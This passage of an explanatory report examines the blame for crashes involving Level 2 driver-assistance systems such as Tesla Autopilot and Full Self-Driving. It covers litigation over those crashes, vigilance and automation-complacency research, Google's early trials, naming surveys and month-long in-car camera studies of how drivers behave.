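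Business groups made the same point that day in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether. The plaintiffs faulted the Model S for lacking safeguards that they did not demand of every car, which the groups see as a penalty for innovation. One could equally say that a car that takes over the steering needs safeguards that an ordinary car does not.

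Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and how the cap is applied could considerably change the amount Tesla owes. Bloom applied it to the full $129 million in compensation, which easily allows the $200 million in punitive damages. The states and the business groups want it applied only to Tesla's $42.6 million share, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and bring Tesla's total to about $170 million.

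The other point could remove the punitive damages entirely. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of another driver killed while using Autopilot seek punitive damages, because Tesla had met industry standards and had repeatedly warned against misuse. Tesla says that federal judges applying Florida law must follow that decision. The decision is the clearest judicial support for Tesla's position so far, but it concerns punitive damages, and a company that doesn't owe those can still owe compensation.

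The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, traveling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a California interstate. His family argued that the name Autopilot and Musk's statements misled buyers, and the judge allowed their fraud claim to go forward. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported the confidential settlement in September. At trial, a jury would have considered the accusation of deceptive marketing that Bloom had kept from the Miami jury.

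### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes the driver blamed in such cases as a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, because after an accident the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little real control.

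One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel misled the operators into acting as if it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them with little practice. In both cases, the operators took much of the public blame for errors that the design had made likely.

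Tesla's best argument is that McGee had plenty of control. He chose the speed, his hands were on the wheel, and he was pressing the accelerator, which turned off the cruise control's braking. He had driven the road dozens of times and had always braked for that stop sign himself. The plaintiffs' side accepted that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on a false reading, whereas McGee wasn't looking at the road.

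This argument is convincing about the last half minute of the trip, but less so about the three months before, when Tesla decided which roads Autopilot would work on and how soon a driver could use it again after a strikeout. McGee exploited those decisions but didn't make them. The jury divided the fault, avoiding both Tesla's position and the outcome Elish warns about, in which the driver takes all the blame.

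The answer also depends heavily on McGee having overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The Ford driver in the San Antonio crash had stopped watching the road but did not override anything. For a driver like that, Tesla's argument has to assume that an ordinary person can keep watching a car that almost always drives well.

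## The human-factors case: people cannot keep watching a machine that rarely fails

Tesla's defense works only if drivers are able to follow its warnings. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events, and many of them doubt that drivers can. In their view, the job itself causes over-reliance, because someone who has to watch a machine that almost never fails will eventually stop watching properly, whatever the machine is called and however many warnings the person has read.

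### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The crews were well trained and had good reason to find the submarines, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked a psychologist, Norman Mackworth, to study the problem.

Mackworth had people watch a kind of clock for two hours and report irregular movements of its hand. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks and called it the vigilance decrement. At least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

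People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, and modern cars very rarely make dangerous mistakes. Psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell a signal from the background and how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. In many of the experiments only the second changed, so tired eyes may have little to do with the misses. As the session went on, people seem to have learned how rare signals were and wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more signals but also raised fewer false alarms. A driver who behaved this way might see the car drift toward a barrier and wait a moment longer than before to react, because the car has always corrected itself.

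Watching is also hard work. In one 40-minute experiment, participants' reports of fatigue rose by 120 percent. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty got slower at spotting targets, and the researchers recommended shifts of an hour at most.

Still, a 10 percent drop is limited, and watching a road is more interesting than watching a clock. When researchers gave people between 6 and 36 things to watch at once, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed some signals throughout. The vigilance decrement can explain why a driver reacts late, but not why a driver would pick up a phone.

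### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge shifted the argument from the person watching the machine to the engineers who design that person's job. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automation. The plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, who then has to check that the computer is doing it properly.

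Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Mackworth's figures don't support a claim that strong, but Bainbridge's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a person who always misses a few events is a poor safeguard when one missed event can be disastrous. She thought an alarm should do the monitoring, but asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

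She was also concerned about operators having to take over from the machine. Their skills fade without use, and they take over only when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be better than average when they are out of practice. They also need to know what has been happening. Operators of manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver looking up from a screen has a second or two to do the same.

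The blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) applies the point about skills to an extreme case, a hypothetical car that needs human help only once in 15,000 miles. Its owner might drive about 50 times in a lifetime, each time in a situation too difficult for the car.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously." BlueCruise did not fail obviously in the San Antonio crash, and the Ford kept going.

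Some failures develop within seconds, and Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle them. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Many road emergencies develop that fast, so her rule, applied strictly, would exclude any Level 2 system that relies on the driver to catch a sudden mistake. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people without driver assistance will still drive and crash, while a plant that is never built can't harm anyone.

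### Complacency in a flight simulator

Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how automation affects the person checking it. They put 40 people through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

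For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

The constant condition included both reliable and unreliable routines. A car that behaves fairly consistently for a while may therefore lull its driver even if it is not excellent.

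The researchers also tested people whose only task was to watch. These participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This counts against the claim that people cannot monitor a machine, at least over half an hour. It fits a narrower claim, that people stop checking when they have other things to do and the automation seems to be handling the checking.

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed only to supervise it, but drivers take on other tasks too. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, said in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* that nobody will buy a partially automated car in order to monitor it. People already eat, put on makeup and talk on the phone while driving, and he expected them to buy such cars so that they could do more of this. Tesla could fairly answer that the experimenters assigned the extra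 tasks, whereas McGee chose to reach for his phone on Card Sound Road.

Experience and clear instructions do not solve the problem, so they do not help Tesla's case. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also covered automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect decision aid instead of their own judgment. They may do something wrong because the aid recommended it, or overlook something because the aid did not flag it. That oversight is much like a driver failing to brake because the car is not braking. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

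### From the cockpit to the car

Hutchins, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and the design expert Donald Norman applied this research to cars in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016). Norman (2016) writes in a summary on his website that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security and that the most dangerous stage is when the automation does most but not all of the job. He calls the requirement that drivers always be ready to take over "very misguided".

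Norman's main reason is that a driver needs, by his estimate, at least 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong and work out what is happening. At 60 mph, the car covers about 900 feet in that time. The estimate is for a driver who has lost track of the road, since an attentive one can brake for an obstacle much sooner. Some drivers don't have 10 seconds, even if they react immediately.

The paper also wrongly described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a struggle for control between the crew and the automation. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and with so little energy that the plane could not clear the trees. A court later convicted the captain of involuntary manslaughter. Norman apologized for repeating a rumor and said that the conclusions did not depend on it. He is right, but the error still counts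 against his side of the argument, because human-factors researchers can evidently be too quick to blame a machine for something its operator chose to do.

### What 300 good trips show

Few drivers know how their car's software works, so they need another way to decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand fully. They define misuse as "inadvertently" violating an assumption that the automation's safety depends on, and so relying on it inappropriately. Tesla treats misuse as ignoring a warning, but a driver can misuse automation in Lee and See's sense without knowing they have done anything wrong. For example, a Ford owner might assume that BlueCruise will slow down for a stopped car at any speed.

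Drivers get much of this trust from trips on which nothing went wrong, but one person's trips are weaker evidence than they feel. Under the statistical rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, you can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For a car that has completed 300 trips without a failure, that limit is 3/300, or 1 percent.

The rule comes from asking how often the system could fail and still have a 5 percent chance of a clean record. If it fails on a share *p* of trips, the chance of *n* good trips in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a car that failed once in every 100 trips would get through 300 trips without a failure about 5 percent of the time.

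An owner who makes two trips a day needs five months to reach 300. The car may be far better than the 1 percent limit, but the owner cannot tell from those trips. To show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, the owner would need 30,000 trips without a failure, or about 41 years of driving twice a day. The calculation also assumes that the roads and the software stay the same, but a software update can change how the car behaves overnight.

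A failure on 1 percent of trips would be terrible if each one caused a crash. Norman notes that the United States had roughly one road death for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2014. By the rule of three, a system would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. An owner cannot collect that much evidence, though a manufacturer with a large fleet can.

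### Why a much better system can be barely safer

If drivers stop watching as a system improves, some of the improvement is lost. A simple formula shows how much:

harm rate = system failure rate × share of failures the human misses

A failure here means a mistake that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. Noticing it too late counts as missing it. The numbers in the table are made up to show how the formula works.

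| System and driver | Failure rate | Share missed | Crashes per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, watchful driver | 1 in 1,000 trips | 10% | 1 |
| Ten times better, equally watchful driver | 1 in 10,000 trips | 10% | 0.1 |
| Ten times better, driver rarely watching | 1 in 10,000 trips | 90% | 0.9 |
| A hundred times better, driver never watching | 1 in 100,000 trips | 100% | 0.1 |

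The tenfold improvement would have prevented nine out of ten crashes if the driver had stayed watchful, but it prevents only one in ten when the driver rarely watches. The owner, who now goes 10,000 trips between failures, may think the new system is wonderful, but it is hardly safer than the old one.

The result can even be worse than before. If the system fails one-fifth as often but the share of failures that drivers miss rises from 5 to 50 percent, the harm rate doubles. Whether anything like this happens on the road depends on how quickly drivers' attention falls, which only studies of actual driving can show.

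The last row of the table is more encouraging. Once the driver has stopped watching completely, attention can't get any worse, so it no longer offsets improvements in the system. An engineer can therefore try to keep the driver watching or build a car that needs no driver. Google tried the first approach and gave it up.

### Why Google gave up on partial automation

In fall 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent automated Lexus cars to employees from other teams. The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane, and switched the system on. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) says that Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention 100 percent of the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

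The volunteers loved it. They found their commutes less stressful and tiring, and one said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. Perhaps that should have been a warning sign that they weren't paying full attention, because people in vigilance experiments find sustained watching exhausting. The footage showed one man turning around at 65 mph to look in the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. *The Handoff Problem* quotes John Markoff of the New York Times, who heard from two former Google engineers that other employees had kissed, climbed into the back seat, or climbed out of an open window while the car was moving.

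Google had also threatened to take the cars away from anyone who broke the rules, Matousek reports in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system similar to Tesla's*. In 2013 an employee fell asleep behind the wheel at about 55 mph. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports that the company decided within a couple of days to work only on cars that needed no human intervention. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said the system had been so advanced that people became too comfortable too quickly. He concluded that the better such a system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

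Google had considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. But Waymo cites research from Virginia Tech in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a 2015 NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At highway speed, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. Even a driver who reacts in time may not understand the traffic well enough to do the right thing. The company also wanted a fully self-driving car because it could carry people who are unable to drive.

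This trial is good evidence that marketing is not the whole problem. Nobody had marketed the system to these employees, although Google had named it "AutoPilot", and they had clearer warnings than most Tesla buyers. Explicit warnings, signed promises and cameras still did not keep everyone watching. But Waymo describes incidents without saying how common they were, so we don't know how many people stopped watching. Waymo also now competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in making partial automation look hopeless.

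When a Waymo car cannot determine how to proceed, it stops in a safe place and requests advice from remote staff, according to *The Handoff Problem*. The staff respond to the car's requests, so its safety does not depend on a passenger noticing a rare mistake. By April 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 US cities.

### Raffi Krikorian's crash

Raffi Krikorian had run Uber's self-driving division for two years, and his team had trained test drivers to decide when and how to intervene. He still crashed his Tesla with FSD on, as he describes in *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (The Atlantic, 2026).

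At first he used FSD by default only on highways. After it did well on a neighborhood street, he began using it regularly on neighborhood streets too. On a Sunday in fall 2025, he was driving his son to a Boy Scouts meeting in his Model X, on a route through Bay Area neighborhoods that they had driven hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion and a stiff neck, his children were unhurt, and the car was totaled.

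Krikorian had used FSD for three years without a crash. If he made two trips a day with it, that is about 2,200 trips. By the rule of three, even that many trips without a crash would show only that FSD caused a crash on fewer than about 1 in 700 trips.

He says the habit led him to monitor the car instead of steering it. When the turn went wrong, he had a fraction of a second to take back control. He thinks almost perfect machines are the dangerous ones, because a machine that often fails keeps people alert and a perfect one needs no supervision. He says drivers must "supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless." He makes the same complaint about chatbots, whose users read the answers carefully at first and later copy them unread.

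His crash is hard to blame on the name "Full Self-Driving", because he knew that FSD was a Level 2 system and had read Tesla's warning against complacency. It is also not clearly a case of inattention, since his hands were on the wheel and he reacted. His memory of the crash is hazy, some details come from one of his sons, and he does not claim to know that Tesla's software caused it. The sudden takeover may have made things worse, so his account is better evidence for what Bainbridge and Norman wrote about takeovers than for the claim that people stop watching.

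Krikorian wants companies to bear part of the cost when they design products that encourage complacency. He points to the Chinese carmaker BYD, which announced in July 2025 that it would pay for damage from crashes involving its self-parking feature, without affecting the driver's insurance.

### Why pilots manage better

Mary Cummings, who later testified against Tesla in the Miami case, told Matousek in 2019 that people will never be able to intervene "reliably enough" to make systems like Autopilot safe. Yet airline pilots spend much of each flight watching reliable automation and mostly do it well, and airliners carry huge numbers of passengers safely. Casner told Scientific American that in 1983 airliners could already fly themselves from just after takeoff through landing.

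Pilots seem to get bored too. They told NASA researchers that they had trouble following what the automation was doing, and Casner says that watching a system that is doing well is very tiring. But an airliner at cruising altitude is five to eight miles up, so the crew usually has minutes to understand a problem. They can turn to emergency checklists, charts that already show the hazards, and each other. When something appears in front of a car, Casner says, "you have one second." Tesla leaves out this difference when it compares Autopilot to an aircraft's autopilot.

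Pilots also train for rare failures. Bainbridge recommended regular practice on realistic simulators for anyone who has to react fast, and thought that the most successful automation might require the most training because its operators get so little practice at work. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study described in the National Academies review, people who had practiced a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no vigilance decrement. Drivers get much less intensive practice from uneventful commutes.

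*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects more broadly to the tradition that Bainbridge began, arguing that researchers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, when few of their own solutions would work without it. This is a useful correction, because an accident report records the one time a person failed to adapt and rarely the many times someone noticed a problem and fixed it. Drivers presumably catch many of their cars' mistakes too, but the more they catch, the more the system depends on them to keep doing it.

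Even people trained and employed to supervise a machine may not be able to step in without the extra time. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian. Krikorian notes that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, looked up and took the wheel with less than a second left.

*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) proposes minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars. This training could teach owners about specific weaknesses, such as BlueCruise's behavior around stopped vehicles at high speed. It would probably help less with an owner who already knows about them and has gone months without seeing one.

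## Whether names and advertising change what drivers believe

The three explanations lead to different predictions about names. If the regulators are right, people who hear "Autopilot" should expect more of the car and supervise it less than people who hear a duller name for the same system. If Tesla is right, its warnings should remove any difference before the first trip. Human-factors researchers would expect names to matter less over time, because drivers of a reliable car grow too confident whatever the system is called.

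The evidence supports the regulators' view that a name changes what people think a car can do. There is much weaker evidence that it also changes how they drive, and most of that evidence comes from one experiment with 90 drivers.

### Five names for the same level of automation

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by auto insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers across the United States by telephone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) explains that each driver answered questions about two names, picked at random from five used for Level 2 systems. IIHS gave only the names, without mentioning the carmakers or describing the systems. It asked which activities would be safe while the system was on, and *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019) gives the answers for about 800 people per name.

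| Activity considered safe | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

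The samples were large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between Autopilot and the next name in the share of people who thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel. Few people thought it safe to nap or watch a video under any name, but the shares were roughly twice as high for Autopilot. The survey gives some support to the California judge's view of what a reasonable consumer would believe, but people who think it safe to take their hands off the wheel may still believe they have to watch the road.

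Tesla could object that these people had seen none of its warnings and that few had ever driven a Level 2 car. Some may also have recognized Autopilot from the news and been responding to several years of publicity as well as to the name.

A modest name can also mislead drivers, though in this case harmlessly. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but just 27 percent thought this was safe.

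*What's In A Name?* (2018), by the American motoring association AAA, reported that 40 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. AAA grouped the names together, so the figure doesn't show which name caused the confusion.

### What the word "Supervised" changes

A newer British survey included both versions of Tesla's other name. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,186 adults in March 2025 for the UK Department for Transport. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports how attentive people thought a driver must be with each system on. All of the systems require full attention.

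| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Adding "Supervised" to the name cut the share of people who thought the car needed no attention from 12 to 4 percent, and the share who thought drivers could take their hands off the wheel from 32 to 22 percent. But most people who changed their answer about attention seem to have gone from "none" to "some", and 44 percent were still wrong about attention under either name. Respondents also saw both versions, which may have made the extra word stand out more than it would in a showroom.

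For Full Self-Driving, 45 percent of respondents correctly said the driver had full legal responsibility, but only 33 percent said the driver had to pay full attention. A warning that mainly tells drivers they are responsible could therefore leave many of them thinking they are allowed to look away for a while.

The name BlueCruise produced the fewest wrong answers, but also the fewest right ones, because nearly half of respondents did not know. A vague name avoids misleading people about the system but does not help them understand it.

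Among people who had driven a car with at least one driver-assistance feature, 52 percent were wrong about Full Self-Driving, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. This may be partly because people without experience were more willing to say they didn't know.

A reader commenting on an Electrek article about Tesla's product names in China complained that a few years of publicity had reversed the meaning of "full self-driving", so that it now described a car whose driver must be ready to take over at any moment. The British answers suggest that many people haven't learned this new meaning, so the name could still mislead them.

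Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to reserve certain terms for vehicles that can drive themselves. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government argues that overselling driver assistance undermines trust in both that technology and self-driving vehicles. Moss and colleagues suggest considering both versions of Full Self-Driving, Autopilot and even "Cruise Control" for the list of reserved terms. People also misjudged how much attention ordinary cruise control requires, so some of the confusion probably has little to do with advertising.

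### One Cadillac with two names

Buyers usually see a system's name along with pictures, a sales pitch and instructions. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested that whole package on a real car in an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. They trained 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C., area, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car before, to use Cadillac's Super Cruise. They hid the Cadillac logos and told some drivers, chosen at random, that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the others that it was called "AutonoDrive".

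Both groups received the same safety facts, and nothing in either version was false, but the emphasis differed. The DriveAssist guide had a photo of a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the driver in the AutonoDrive guide was smiling with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video described what the system could do in an energetic voice, then read its limits quickly in a flat one.

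The first result favors Tesla. After training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. Drivers can evidently understand a clear instruction despite an ambitious name.

But in all eight potential collisions the researchers described, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid the collision on its own. Members of this group were also more willing to eat or hold a phone to their ear while driving. Like George McGee before the crash on Card Sound Road, they knew that driving was their job but still counted on the car to respond to hazards.

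After driving the car, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist group did. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they can see it is misleading.

### What the two groups did on the road

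Each driver then drove the Cadillac about 31 miles on a Maryland highway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group kept both hands away from the wheel 88 percent of the time and their feet away from the pedals 70 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 54 percent for the DriveAssist group.

This is the best evidence that branding affects conduct, but it isn't evidence of misuse. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are facing the road. Singer and Jenness compared five aspects of the driving, but not where people looked.

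They also tested how quickly drivers took over. Near the far end of the route, the system stopped steering without advance notice, beeped and flashed a red light. About a fifth of the drivers took more than four seconds to grasp the wheel, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups, though 23 percent of the AutonoDrive group took longer than five seconds, compared with 6 percent of the DriveAssist group. But the researcher often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened their times, and some drivers may have been waiting for the expert beside them to say something.

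Even the differences in hand and foot position cannot be attributed to the name alone, because the wording, pictures and tone changed along with it. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the experiment, also treats name and description together as "branding".

A German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), summarized by Singer and Jenness, found a clearer effect on behavior. Participants received an introduction to a Level 3 system designed either to raise or to lower their trust in it. Those given the trust-raising introduction looked away from the road more, responded more slowly to an urgent takeover, and were more likely to crash. However, a Level 3 system allows drivers to look away until it signals them to take over, and a whole introduction is a much stronger influence than a name.

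Seeing the system work may matter more than reading about it. In the AAA Foundation experiment, some drivers learned by riding along while a researcher demonstrated the car. They later kept their feet away from the pedals 79 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who had watched a video, and were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. Tesla's free 30-day trials of FSD also show owners the system at work.

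### Half an hour of good driving

The drive itself made both groups more confident, including about things the car could not do. Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards 62 percent did.

The groups differed on all eight collision situations before the drive but on only three after it, mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. About 30 minutes of smooth driving undid part of what the cautious training had achieved, much as human-factors researchers would predict.

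Experience can instead correct mistaken beliefs. In an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), 51 people read accurate or inaccurate descriptions of adaptive cruise control, and their beliefs became more accurate over three trips. Singer and Jenness think their own results differed because their drivers rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong. Most commutes rarely present such situations either. In another study, 15 people drove the same real route ten times with adaptive cruise control and tended to forget the limits they had learned in training but never encountered.

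Tesla repeats its warning each time the driver turns on Autosteer, but the warning does not remind drivers which hazards the car might miss, the kind of knowledge that faded.

### Why Cadillac owners trusted their cars most

In a later phone and online survey, in 2021, IIHS questioned 604 people who regularly used one of three systems. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) gives the results, which IIHS first announced in 2022.

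| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Had to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Carmaker allows hands off the wheel | Under certain conditions | No | No |
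| Male | 68% | 71% | 52% |
| Aged 55 or older | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| Answered by phone | 90% | 33% | 50% |

The Cadillac figure weakens the case for putting most of the blame on Tesla's names. "Super Cruise" implies a less capable system than "Autopilot", and in the naming survey far fewer people thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel under that name. Yet Cadillac owners were the most comfortable with not watching the road. If the name were the main influence on regular users, Tesla owners should have been the most comfortable.

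The hands-free design is a likely reason, since a car that lets drivers put their hands in their laps seems to need less from them. Advertising may be another reason. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes Super Cruise commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. IIHS thinks design and marketing both contributed, but the survey did not test whether owners who had seen the commercials behaved differently.

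The groups of owners also differed in sex and age. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were mostly men, which might explain part of their lead over ProPILOT Assist users. Age explains that lead less easily, because Super Cruise users were the oldest group and Autopilot users the youngest. How people answered the survey could matter too. If they admit more on a web form than to an interviewer, the survey understates Super Cruise users' lead.

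Tesla looks worse when the type of road is considered. Of the Cadillac owners who were comfortable not watching, 95 percent had free-flowing highways with ramps in mind, and only 13 percent included roads with traffic lights. Among comfortable Autopilot users, 51 percent included roads with traffic lights. Those who included such roads made up about 7 percent of all the Cadillac owners and 21 percent of all the Tesla owners. The names may not explain this gap, because Super Cruise worked only on mapped, divided highways, while Autopilot could be used almost anywhere.

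Greater exposure may also explain why nearly half of Autopilot users had faced a sudden takeover, since they drove more often and more of them had owned their cars for over two years. Still, the group as a whole had evidently not learned from those surprises to keep watching.

Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist are easier to compare, because both required hands on the wheel. Autopilot led by 15 points in the naming survey, where people heard only the names, and by 30 points when owners were asked about not watching the road. The questions differ, but something besides the name probably contributed to the gap among owners. Mueller and colleagues point to the steering. ProPILOT Assist keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane, but Autopilot's lane centering switches off, which may discourage drivers from steering. They say they cannot use their data to separate the effects of the drivers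 from those of the design.

Some people also seem to have answered carelessly. Six percent of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off.

Tesla may have accidentally created a better test when it dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe, as Lambert reported. If Tesla changed nothing else at the same time, cabin cameras could show whether the same owners, driving the same roads, paid more attention to the road under the new name. New buyers would be more informative, because existing owners had already formed their habits under the old name.

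## Whether drivers stop watching as they get used to the system

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put cameras in cars and recorded volunteers for a month at a time to see how people behave after weeks with the same car, which surveys and half-hour test drives can't show. Drivers let go of the wheel and did other things more often with partial automation on, and many did so more as the weeks passed. It is less clear that they stopped catching the system's mistakes, and one large MIT study found no sign that they had.

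### A month with a Volvo

In the first of these studies, 20 people in Massachusetts each drove one of two cars for a month. Ten had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control but no steering assistance. The researchers noted when drivers took both hands off the wheel or turned to something else, such as a phone or the controls on the console.

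The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the Volvo footage, so they coded it again and dropped the Range Rovers from the paper. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of inattention after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

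The second figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how long drivers had their hands off the wheel. A driver who goes from one second of hands-off driving an hour to 17 seconds has the same ratio as one who goes from one minute to 17 minutes. With ten drivers, one or two unusual people could also change the result a lot. IIHS originally reported that the drivers were about equally attentive with and without automation when they first got the cars, and that a difference appeared later. Complacency theory predicts this pattern, but the comparison relied partly on the faulty coding.

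The Range Rover data had no apparent errors. Those drivers looked at or picked up their phones more with cruise control on, and increasingly so over the month, but they did not text more as they got used to it. They also did not let go of the wheel more than in manual driving, presumably because they still had to steer.

A larger study followed 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) explains that Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted.

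The first two groups did more of this in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group hardly changed, but only because its members were distracted from the start, for more than 30 percent of the time they had Pilot Assist on. The researchers had chosen this group, unlike the others, for driving a lot on highways, and could not say whether the updates explained the differences.

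Drivers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch it on first, in which case some of the distraction would have happened anyway. This can't easily explain why the first two groups became more distracted over the month, unless they were also learning to save activities like this for when Pilot Assist was on.

### How new Tesla drivers learned the timing of the warnings

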